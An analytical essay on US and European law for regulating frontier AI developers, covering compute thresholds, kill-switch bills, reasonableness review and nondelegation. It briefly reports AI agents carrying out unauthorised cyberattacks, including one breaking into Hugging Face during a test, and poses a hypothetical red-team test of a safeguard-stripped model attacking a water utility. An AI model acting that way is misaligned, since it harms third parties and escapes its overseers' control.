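# General regulatory authority over frontier AI and the duties developers owe the public

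## What is a general power to protect health, safety and welfare?

A general power to protect health, safety and welfare is legal authority to act against dangers to the public by any reasonable means. The legislature sets the purpose but does not specify the measures. In the United States, each state has this power because it is a state. Lawyers call it the police power, but it also covers quarantines, building codes and food inspection. A statute can give a regulator a narrower version, called a general mandate, for a particular field. Companies in that field may also owe a general duty of care, which requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm without listing those steps in advance.

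Policymakers in Washington and several state capitals are now debating whether to use these old legal tools on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that six technology chief executives signed a voluntary accord on AI with President Trump in September 2026. Congress had not yet passed any of the mandatory proposals before it as of November 2026, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam's survey *United States*. California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut had passed their own laws.

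### What counts as frontier AI

Foundation models are general-purpose models that are expensive to produce and on which other companies build many different applications. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by California's governor, uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable foundation models. This works as a description but is a poor legal test, because the most capable models change over time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects several rival definitions, based on how a model compares with the best current models, whether its capabilities are dangerous enough to threaten public safety, or how much computation was used to build it. A few people dismiss the term as hype.

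US lawmakers have mostly defined frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A machine performing a quadrillion of these arithmetic steps every second would need more than three thousand years to reach that total. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer, and one with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large" frontier developer with heavier duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, used the same threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic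 risk if its training computation exceeds 10^25 operations, a threshold ten times lower.

A legislature cares about what a model can do and who will use it to do harm, but nobody can test a model before it exists or count its users before its release. Training compute is a proxy that is available much earlier. Bommasani and colleagues explain that a developer estimates it for its own budget before training begins, that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to check the figure from outside. A company can therefore know before training whether a law based on compute will apply to it.

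Training compute is becoming a less reliable proxy. Better algorithms extract the same capability from less computation, and developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and can still change what a model will do. Developers also now get better answers by using more computation while the model is running (inference), letting it work longer on each problem. This is one reason *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats early reliance on pre-training compute as an example of a proxy going wrong. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold regimes and found that none attached obligations to inference.

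Researchers disagree about what to do with compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes one camp that defends them if lawmakers design them well, another that rejects them as poor measures of risk, and a third that would use them only alongside other tests. Bommasani and colleagues are closest to the third camp and would keep compute, if at all, as an easy first filter. That seems right, because a compute threshold is a tolerable way to decide which companies a regulator should look at but a poor basis for setting their duties.

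### From statute to order

Governments usually regulate companies in three steps. First, a legislature passes a statute that states a purpose and gives an agency specific powers to pursue it. The agency then writes rules, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments, that bind every company of the kind they describe. Finally, the agency can order a particular company to hand over records, fix a fault or stop an activity. If a company persuades a court that the statute does not support a rule, or that neither the statute nor the rule supports an order, the court will set that rule or order aside.

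The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, is a small example of the chain from statute to rules to orders. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security to make rules within 90 days requiring covered companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Companies would have to report covered incidents to the department within 15 days. After consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, the department could order a particular company to slow or stop a system. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

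A statute can take years and a rule many months, whereas an official can sign an order in an afternoon. When a legislature puts more detail in the statute, its elected members decide more themselves, but mistakes in that detail take longer to correct.

### Rules, mandates and duties

A specific rule sets out exactly what a company must do. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. There is little room for dispute about whether a report met its deadline.

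Under a general mandate, the legislature leaves most of the rules' content to the regulator. The draft SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, is an example. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), frontier models would have to meet safety standards that the government sets, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also make companies specify, and keep to, limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Congress would choose the goal and the institution, and officials would later decide what "safe" requires of a given model.

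A general duty of care requires a developer to decide for itself what precautions the danger calls for and to answer for that choice afterwards. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would place a legal duty on AI companies to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The proposal is still only a framework and does not define "AI company". Colorado enacted a narrower duty in 2024, which requires companies that develop high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" that those systems do not discriminate against consumers. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reported in March 2026 that the state had delayed the starting date to at least June of that year.

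In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature says that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Findings explain why a legislature acted but impose no obligations, and the binding sections of SB 53 contain no general duty to take such care.

A law can usefully combine these instruments, because a regulator with a broad mandate needs an obligation to enforce before its detailed rules are ready, and a developer under a broad duty needs someone to explain what the duty means in practice.

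### Who holds the power in the United States

A state legislature can use its police power to protect health, safety, morals and the general welfare without pointing to a clause in the US Constitution that authorizes it to act. The state's own constitution, federal law and individual rights limit this power, and courts can ask whether a measure is reasonable. California's legislators could therefore write SB 53 without explaining what gave them authority over AI models.

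The legislature holds this power, and other officials mostly exercise it by delegation. Agencies, cities and governors have the authority that the state constitution or a statute assigns to them. When governors ordered businesses to close during the Covid pandemic, opponents sued, arguing that no statute authorised the orders or that the statute gave governors more power than the legislature could constitutionally delegate.

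Congress, unlike the states, has no general power to protect health and safety. It has only the powers the Constitution lists. The words "general welfare" do appear there, but in a clause about taxing and spending. Congress's most important power for regulating business is its power over commerce among the states, which is broad but limited. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools because possessing a gun there was not commercial activity. Frontier AI falls much more clearly within the commerce power. A developer in California may train a model in data centres in other states and sell access to it in all fifty. As long as Congress is regulating that business, it can probably do most of what a state could.

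A federal agency is more limited still, because it has only the power that a statute gives it. Even if the Commerce Secretary correctly believes that a model is dangerous, the department's lawyers must point to a section of an Act of Congress that authorises the order, possibly one written for another purpose.

### What happened with steamboats

Congress faced an earlier version of this problem with steamboats. In April 1838 the four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving roughly 150 people dead or missing, and later that year Congress passed its first steamboat safety law. The law required inspectors to judge whether hulls were sound and boilers safe, and it required owners to carry "suitable" lifeboats. Congress did not define these terms or create an agency to define them. Federal district judges appointed the inspectors locally, many of the people who understood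 boilers had a financial interest in the business, and one inspector might approve equipment that another would have rejected.

Congress next wrote more detailed rules. Its 1852 Act, passed 33 days after the wreck of the *Henry Clay*, named the permitted boiler materials, prescribed a pressure test and required licences for pilots and engineers, but enforcement stayed local. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, blew up near Memphis, killing an estimated 1,700 or more. In 1871 Congress set up a central Steamboat Inspection Service and gave it broad authority to write safety rules, inspect vessels, license officers and investigate accidents.

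The *Sultana* was already breaking the 1852 rules when it exploded, so this history only partly supports the broad mandate. Weak enforcement contributed to those deaths at least as much as narrow drafting did. The 1838 law also shows how little broad wording achieves without a competent body to enforce it.

### Arguments for and against breadth

The main argument for a broad mandate is that the danger changes faster than legislators can amend a list. According to AP, the public knew AI two years ago mostly for answering research questions and generating images; frontier models have since carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Even a well-chosen threshold can become outdated. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Analysts at the Center for a New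 American Security, a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of a training run that size would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Within a few years, a model just above the computing threshold would have cost too little to be covered, though it would have been no less capable.

Lists can also have gaps from the day they are written. Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and incidents outside structured testing. But the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast points out, so the bill apparently would not have covered the event that prompted it. A regulator with a mandate to protect public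 safety would have had authority over the breach.

However, companies need to know what the law requires of them. A 15-day deadline is clear, but "unacceptably dangerous" is not, and a developer may have spent a great deal on training before it learns how the regulator interprets the phrase. Curl and Rozenshtein stress how hard it is to define "safe enough" for systems that fail in unpredictable ways, and warn that extensive testing requirements favour large companies, which can absorb the cost more easily. A broad mandate leaves the definition to an agency, which may have more expertise than the legislature but faces the same difficulty. Published guidance can reduce the uncertainty over time, so this objection is real but probably manageable.

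The worry that officials will use the power for political ends is harder to answer. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a government allowed to cut companies off from computing resources, as some have proposed, might target companies the ruling party dislikes, or use the threat to extract concessions unrelated to safety. A power to block a model's release could be misused in the same ways. If the statute barely specifies when officials may use the power, a company that suspects a political motive has little basis in the text for challenging them.

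Laws and bills also differ in who decides which models they cover. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust its definitions, but legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis. Now the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which must pass a new law to change them. This keeps elected members in control, but the law may become outdated while they deliberate. The EU's AI Act takes a middle course. Its 10^25 threshold is the default, but the regulator may also consider a model's measured capabilities, the size of its training data or its number of business users, and a scientific panel can raise an alert about a model below the threshold.

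A broad mandate can also be slow to take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The exception is the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders, which would begin almost at once. So the only part of the mandate that could keep pace with the technology would operate before any detailed rules exist, when the fear of arbitrary use is most compelling.

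## How does a reasonableness limit restrain a regulator?

A company that receives a halting order before any detailed rules exist will probably argue that the order is unreasonable. Whether that argument succeeds depends on which law the court applies. American judges use the word "reasonable" for several tests. Governments almost always pass one of them, but they can fail the others if they lack evidence. European courts apply a test called proportionality, which includes asking whether a milder measure would have worked.

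### Vaccination and bakeries

In 1902 smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A state statute let local boards of health require vaccination whenever "in [their] opinion" public health or safety made it necessary. The Cambridge board ordered vaccination for every inhabitant not successfully vaccinated in roughly the past five years. A resident named Jacobson refused, and a court fined him five dollars. At trial he had offered to prove that vaccination was useless or harmful, but the judge excluded all his evidence as immaterial.

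Henning Jacobson lost again at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that the legislature must have known about the rival medical theories and was entitled to choose between them. It was not a court's job to decide which method would best protect the public. Judges should strike down a health law only if it had "no real or substantial relation" to health or safety, or if it plainly violated a constitutional right.

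Harlan left room for exceptions. Courts could step in if officials used a valid power arbitrarily against particular people or went far beyond what public safety required. In the opinion's closing passage, which the Curry TB Center's *Jacobson vs Massachusetts* (2023) reproduces, he added that judges should presume the legislature intended exceptions wherever a law's literal terms would produce oppression. An adult whom vaccination would seriously injure could presumably have claimed one. Massachusetts's own lawyers had cited an example of abuse from San Francisco, where a federal court in 1900 ended a plague quarantine of Chinatown that officials enforced only against Chinese residents.

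Two months after *Jacobson*, the same Court was much less deferential. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), it voted 5–4 to strike down a law that limited bakers to ten hours' work a day and sixty a week. New York defended the law as a health measure. The majority did not believe that baking was unhealthy enough to justify the limit, and held that the limit interfered with the freedom of employers and workers to make contracts. Harlan dissented, citing medical evidence about flour dust and bakers' lungs. Over the next three decades, federal courts struck down many other economic regulations on similar grounds, though far from all of them. This approach was weak because it let judges overrule legislators on health questions that the judges understood no better.

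### What federal courts ask now

The Supreme Court abandoned the *Lochner* approach in the late 1930s. Federal courts now give ordinary economic regulation rational-basis review. They uphold a law if any reasonably conceivable set of facts could justify it, even if the legislature never considered those facts or collected evidence for them. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Court unanimously upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription, though it accepted that the requirement might be needless and wasteful in many cases.

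Challengers occasionally win, mostly when judges suspect prejudice. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against a Texas city that had demanded a special permit for a home for people with intellectual disabilities. Judges also examine laws that burden speech and certain other rights much more closely.

A few writers want courts to examine state AI laws more closely. Frazier and Langrée, in *Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, compare these laws with quarantines, which in their view restrict liberty only as far as residents' vital interests require. They think California's SB 53 is open to challenge partly because its protection of Californians is "diffuse at best". This is a weak argument that the law is unreasonable, because a diffuse benefit is enough under rational-basis review, and one of the main cases they cite, *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), was about limits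 on religious worship. Their objection that such laws regulate companies outside the state is more serious, but it concerns the division of power between the states and the federal government.

### A stricter test in Georgia

State courts can read their own constitutions more strictly, as the Supreme Court of Georgia did in *Raffensperger v. Jackson* (2023). A 2016 Georgia law restricted most paid breastfeeding support to people with a specific private certificate, which required 14 courses and at least 300 hours of supervised clinical work. About 470 people in the state held it. About 735 others held a rival certificate based on a 52-hour course, and the law would have barred them from much of the work they were already doing.

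The Georgia court set out its test in three steps:

1. The challenger shows that the occupation is otherwise lawful and that the law burdens it.
2. The state names a specific interest in health, safety or public morals, though it need not prove that the law serves that interest. A general wish for better-quality services is not enough.
3. The challenger shows that the restriction is not reasonably necessary to the interest the state has named.

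The official responsible for the licences admitted that he knew of nobody harmed by an uncertified adviser. A state review council had studied an earlier version of the bill, found no substantive evidence of harm, and warned that excluding most existing advisers might put mothers and babies at greater risk. At oral argument the state suggested that poor advice could lead a mother to stop breastfeeding too early. The judges called this speculation and struck down the law, though a federal court would probably have upheld it on the same speculation.

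### Reviewing an agency's reasons

A federal agency must comply with both the Constitution and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had required cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, then dropped the requirement because manufacturers planned to install belts that passengers could detach. The Supreme Court found that decision arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

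Under this test an agency must examine the relevant evidence, respond to important objections and obvious alternatives, and explain how the facts led to its decision. Judges may uphold a decision they would not have made themselves, but they consider only the reasons the agency gave at the time. A lawyer defending an agency's decision under the 1946 Act therefore cannot offer a new justification in court, as a government lawyer can under rational-basis review. A company that wins may still gain little, because the court usually sends the decision back and the agency can make it again with better reasons.

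### The Benzene case

Congress can also write a reasonableness limit into the statute that gives an agency its power. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 defines a workplace safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". For toxic substances, another section requires the Secretary of Labor to choose the standard that best protects workers from material harm "to the extent feasible".

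Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1971 the Secretary limited it to 10 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air. Researchers later found at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia among workers exposed at two Ohio factories in the 1940s. But there was little evidence of danger at 10 ppm or below. One Dow Chemical study found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would have been expected. The researchers did not treat this as proof, because all three workers had probably handled other suspected carcinogens.

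The general policy of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which acts for the Secretary, was to presume that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. In 1978 it cut the benzene limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. It estimated that companies would spend about $266 million on equipment, up to $205 million on first-year operating costs and $34 million a year after that. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene. The initial cost per worker ranged from $1,390 in rubber manufacturing to $82,000 in the part of the oil refining industry that produced benzene.

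In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), five justices voted against OSHA's new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the lead opinion for a plurality, the largest group on the winning side but less than a majority of the Court. He reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling them unsafe. The Secretary therefore had to find, before setting a permanent standard, that workers faced a significant risk and that a change in practices could reduce it. OSHA had relied on its general policy and made no such finding.

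Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water carries a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk is clearly not significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour that contains 2% benzene carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well want to act. He said the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and left the agency to decide, in the first instance, which risks are significant.

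OSHA may have been closer to meeting this test than the result suggests. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. This comes to one death per 90,000 years of work, or roughly a one-in-2,000 chance of death over a 45-year career. The industry's own ceiling was about half the odds that Stevens thought might justify action. OSHA could have accepted the figure for the sake of argument and explained why two deaths were too many. Instead it rejected the estimate and relied on its policy. In 1987 it adopted the 1 ppm limit again, this time with numerical estimates of the risk.

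Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting for four justices, objected that the evidence would often be too poor for an agency to show that a risk was significant, so workers would bear the risk of scientific uncertainty. A later decision about cottonseed mills gives his objection some support. According to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice, medical experts agreed that the dust in the mills was more than a nuisance and unanimously recommended medical checks for the workers. In 1985 the Secretary nevertheless found too little evidence that the dust posed a significant risk and that lower exposure limits would substantially reduce it.

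Stevens did not decide whether the benefits of a standard must also justify its costs. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act did not require this comparison for toxic substances. Once OSHA has shown a significant risk, it can require as much protection as is feasible.

### Proportionality in Europe

German administrative courts developed proportionality in the nineteenth century to control the police, and the courts of the European Union later adopted it. Under this test, a measure must pursue a legitimate aim and be suitable for achieving it. It must also be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work as well. Its burdens must not be excessive compared with its benefits. An American court applying rational-basis review would ignore both less restrictive alternatives and the balance of burdens and benefits.

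European judges are more deferential in practice than these steps suggest. When a decision involves complex science or policy, they generally intervene only if the measure is manifestly inappropriate. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a manufacturer challenged an EU ban on feeding the antibiotic virginiamycin to farm animals. EU governments feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people, but the EU's own scientific committee did not think the evidence justified a ban. The court upheld the ban and held that officials could act before the science was settled. However, they could not act on a purely hypothetical risk, and they had to explain why they were departing from their scientific advice.

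### A hypothetical suspension

In a hypothetical case, a statute lets a regulator take measures "reasonably necessary" to protect the public from frontier models. Government testers remove the safeguards from a model already on sale and have it attack a simulated water utility 200 times. It succeeds 12 times. The developer repeats the 200 attempts using the commercial version, with safeguards on, and none succeeds. The developer argues that customers cannot remove the safeguards because the model runs on the developer's own servers. The testers reply that somebody will find a way around the safeguards. The regulator suspends the model nationwide for 30 days.

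Neither test measures the probability of harm. The testers' 6% is a success rate in a simulation with the safeguards removed. To estimate how many real attacks to expect, the regulator would also need to know how many people will try, how many of them will get past the safeguards, and how much harder a real utility is to attack. The developer's result does not prove safety either. Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 200 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

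Under rational-basis review the order would almost certainly stand, probably even without test results. A court following *Jacobson* would also refuse to choose between the two groups of testers. The developer could reasonably argue that *Jacobson* is different because nobody disputed the presence of smallpox in Cambridge, whereas the danger here is in dispute. It would have a better argument if the regulator had left a rival's model with the same score on sale and could not explain why. A judge of the *Lochner* period would have decided personally which tests to believe, so the result would have depended on the judge.

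In Georgia, the developer would first have to persuade the court that selling access to a model counts as pursuing an occupation. Even then it would probably lose, because the state could name a specific danger and produce some evidence for it, which the licensing official in the breastfeeding case could not do. The developer's chances would improve if equally capable models had been on sale for years without causing harm.

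The outcome of arbitrary-and-capricious review would depend on the regulator's written reasons. If the regulator ignored the developer's results, or did not explain why a test without safeguards matters for a product that has them, a court could well set the order aside. The order would be much more likely to survive review if the regulator's testers had got past the commercial version's safeguards even two or three times.

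If the court read "reasonably necessary" as the plurality did in the Benzene case, the regulator would need to find that the risk was significant and that the suspension would reduce it. The 12 successes could support that finding, but the regulator would still have to make it. A regulator that wrote "no model can be proved safe, so we suspend any model with a dangerous capability" would be repeating OSHA's mistake. It would also have trouble showing that a suspension reduced the risk if anyone could download an equally capable model for free. But the Benzene case concerned a permanent standard, under an Act in which Congress had refused to let the Secretary shut down plants on his own authority. A court might accept less evidence for a 30-day suspension if the statute clearly provided for one.

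In a European court, the dispute would probably centre on necessity. The regulator could have switched off the model's access to network tools, or restricted the model to customers whose identity the developer had checked. If either step would have protected the public equally well, a total suspension was unnecessary. The 30-day limit makes the suspension much easier to defend than an open-ended order.

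### Acting without a probability

The order would not fail any of these tests merely because it lacked a probability of harm. In the Benzene case, Stevens wrote that the agency did not have to calculate the exact probability of harm or come close to scientific certainty. It could make cautious assumptions and risk overprotecting people, as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supported them. Marshall pointed out that a majority of the justices rejected the idea that an agency must quantify a risk before acting.

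The burden of proof is a bigger obstacle. Stevens wrote that the agency had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. Only three justices, including him, endorsed that part of the opinion, which also contains the one-in-a-thousand illustration. If a court followed it anyway and the experts were evenly split over the hypothetical model, the regulator would lose. A legislature can prevent this by placing the burden on the developer, and Stevens noted that Congress had done so for some toxic substances. Evidence about frontier models will often be incomplete, so who bears the burden probably matters more than whether the statute says "reasonable", "necessary" or "appropriate".

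A regulator can also begin with a measure that needs less justification. Stevens suggested that OSHA could require air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed below the legal limit, then tighten the limit if the results showed it was too high. The regulator in the example could let the model stay on sale while requiring the developer to record attempts to get past the model's safeguards and report how many succeeded. After a few months, the regulator would know much more about two of the numbers it was missing, and any later suspension would be easier to defend.

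## How broadly may a legislature write the mandate?

A developer that receives a suspension order can challenge the statute behind it as well as the order itself. The US Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress, and the Supreme Court has long held that Congress may not delegate that power. Under this nondelegation doctrine, a court should strike down a mandate so vague that the regulator is really making the law. Federal courts almost never enforce the doctrine. They are much more willing to uphold a broad statute and then rule that it does not cover what the regulator did.

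### The intelligible principle

Under federal law, Congress may leave decisions to officials if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court set this test in 1928, when it upheld a law that let the President adjust tariffs. Justice Elena Kagan restated it in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), writing that Congress must make clear what general policy the agency is to pursue and where its authority stops, so that courts and the public can tell whether the agency has followed the law. Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. An agency that defines "country elevators" for storing grain needs very little, whereas one whose rules affect the whole economy needs a good deal.

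The Supreme Court has only twice struck down a federal law for delegating power too broadly, both times in 1935. One law let the President ban certain oil shipments without specifying when or why he should. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for industries across the country. Since then the Court has upheld powers to license radio stations in the "public interest", to set "fair and equitable" prices in wartime, and to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health".

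"Public interest" mandates have survived because judges interpret the phrase according to the purposes of the statute, not as a reference to public welfare in general. This reading keeps the mandate valid but narrows the regulator's authority. If Congress told an AI regulator to act in the public interest, in an Act otherwise about catastrophic risk, the mandate would probably be valid. But the regulator would struggle to use it against a model whose only harm was putting translators out of work.

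### The challenge to workplace safety

A general AI mandate would probably resemble the Secretary of Labor's power to set "reasonably necessary or appropriate" standards under the Occupational Safety and Health Act. In *Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Su* (2023), an industrial contractor argued that those words gave the Secretary no real guidance. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument by two votes to one.

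The majority found several limits in the Act. Congress confined the Secretary to workplaces and set the penalties itself. The majority also applied the significant-risk requirement from the Benzene case. In its view, the Secretary had to act once he found such a risk, although Congress wrote only that he "may".

Judge John Nalbandian dissented, arguing that a valid delegation needs either a fact that officials must find before they act or a standard that guides their action. He found neither. He read "may" in its normal sense, as letting the Secretary choose whether to act. He also argued that the "or" in "reasonably necessary or appropriate" lets the Secretary skip necessity and require whatever he considers suitable. Congress had been much more specific about toxic substances, he noted, requiring the best available evidence and attention to feasibility.

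Nalbandian has the better reading of "may", but precedent was heavily against him. He acknowledged a study that found only one nondelegation challenge between 1940 and 2015 that had succeeded in the lower federal courts and survived appeal. In July 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Su*. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, repeating his view that the intelligible-principle test is too weak to keep legislative power in Congress. The drafters of an AI statute can easily avoid most of this dispute by writing the required finding into the section that grants the power.

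### A charge with no cap

Opponents of broad delegation had a better chance a year later. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. For the first quarter of 2022, it set the charge at 25.2% of their projected revenue. Congress had told the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount but had set no maximum. The nonprofit Consumers' Research argued that such a charge needed a numerical limit.

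The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Kagan pointed out that a cap of $5 trillion would satisfy the challengers without restraining anyone. The word "sufficient" does restrain the FCC, because it rules out too much as well as too little. If you ask a friend to order sufficient food for five people and they order 500 boxes of pizza, they have not done what you asked. Congress had also specified what the funding must be sufficient for. It named the beneficiaries and limited the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and already in most homes.

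Congress had described the subsidised service as an "evolving level" that the FCC should update as technology advances. The challengers thought this let the FCC redefine its own job. Kagan replied that a fixed definition would soon have been obsolete, and that the criteria for choosing services stayed the same even as the services changed. An AI statute could use the same structure, with a fixed list of harms to prevent and a changing list of tests and safeguards.

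The other part concerns the private company that estimates the fund's income and costs. The Court allowed this arrangement because the FCC makes the final decision. An AI regulator could therefore rely on outside evaluators for advice, as long as its own officials decided whether to suspend a model. It probably could not let the largest developers write binding rules for their smaller rivals. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that gave some coal producers that kind of power over the rest of their industry.

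A stricter federal test now looks unlikely for some time, because Chief Justice John Roberts, who had joined a 2019 dissent calling for one, joined Kagan's opinion in 2025. But the decision does not prove that a bare instruction to keep the public safe would survive, since the communications statute was far more detailed.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who also joined the majority, suggested that courts might apply a stricter test to independent agencies, whose heads the President cannot remove at will, or that Congress might need to approve those agencies' rules. Making an AI regulator independent is the obvious way to keep a President from using it against companies he dislikes, but it would also make the mandate easier to challenge in court.

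### Broad text, narrow reading

Kavanaugh had little concern about the delegation itself, partly because courts now have two other ways to control agencies. The first comes from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which herring fishermen challenged a rule that made them pay for government-approved observers on their boats. For forty years, federal judges had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that practice, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

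Agencies still have discretion where Congress clearly gives it to them, and the Court named "appropriate" and "reasonable" as words that can grant it. Suppose a statute covers "frontier models" and requires "reasonable" security. If the regulator claims that a small model trained on a large one's outputs is a frontier model, a judge will decide the question without deferring to the regulator. If the regulator requires developers to keep model weights on isolated servers, the judge will ask whether the requirement is within the bounds of "reasonable" and whether the regulator explained it properly. Congress should therefore grant discretion explicitly and not rely on courts to find it in unclear definitions.

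The second control is the major questions doctrine. Courts presume that Congress keeps decisions of vast economic or political significance for itself unless it clearly gives them to an agency. In 2021 federal health officials banned evictions in counties with high levels of Covid, which then covered at least 80% of the country. They relied on a 1944 law that lets them make regulations they judge "necessary" to stop disease from spreading. The Supreme Court blocked the ban. The law's next sentence mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination, and the justices did not believe Congress had meant to include landlords' contracts.

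A few months later the Court blocked a federal rule that would have required about 84 million workers to be vaccinated or tested. The government had issued it under the Act that Allstates challenged. The justices accepted that the Secretary could regulate dangers at work but held that this power did not cover a danger people face everywhere. The Sixth Circuit explained that a nondelegation challenger argues that Congress gave too little guidance, while a major questions challenger argues that Congress never gave the agency the power it claims.

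Licensing frontier models or blocking their release would very probably count as a major question. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for these models. The major questions doctrine is a rule for reading statutes, so Congress can satisfy it by naming the power in the statute. Mark and Scher's other concern, that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI, is harder to fix by careful wording.

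### The 2026 tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property after declaring an emergency. President Trump used it to impose tariffs on most of the world. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Act did not authorize the tariffs. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Roberts as writing that the two words "cannot bear such weight". He noted that the Act does not mention tariffs and that no earlier President had used it to impose them.

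All six justices in the majority agreed about the text, but only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part in which Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine. That part therefore sets no precedent, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *Feb 20 Supreme Court Update*. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented.

The firmest lesson for other statutes is that a power to regulate does not automatically include a power to tax. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* treats this distinction as the core of the decision. If Congress wants an AI regulator to charge developers for safety testing or impose a levy on large training runs, it should say so in the statute, though the FCC case shows that it need not fix the amount.

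It is less certain whether the major questions doctrine applies to national security. In 2025 Kavanaugh wrote that the Supreme Court had never applied it to national security or foreign policy. A year later three justices were ready to apply it to an emergency statute about foreign trade, but they lacked a majority. Officials who use an old security law against an AI model can still argue that the doctrine does not apply. They will find it harder to answer Roberts's point about past practice, because the first order against a model will have no precedent.

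Even a successful challenge takes time. Trump announced his worldwide "reciprocal" tariffs in April 2025, and lower courts ruled against him but paused their rulings during the appeals (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Importers kept paying the tariffs until the following February. If a frontier developer had to obey an invalid order for those ten months, its model might be out of date before the developer won.

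### Stricter rules in the states

Federal precedents on delegation do not bind state courts when they interpret their states' constitutions. A 1945 Michigan law let governors respond to a public emergency with "reasonable" orders that they considered "necessary" to protect life and property. Governor Gretchen Whitmer used it to close businesses and keep people at home during the Covid pandemic. In October 2020 the Michigan Supreme Court struck the law down by four votes to three.

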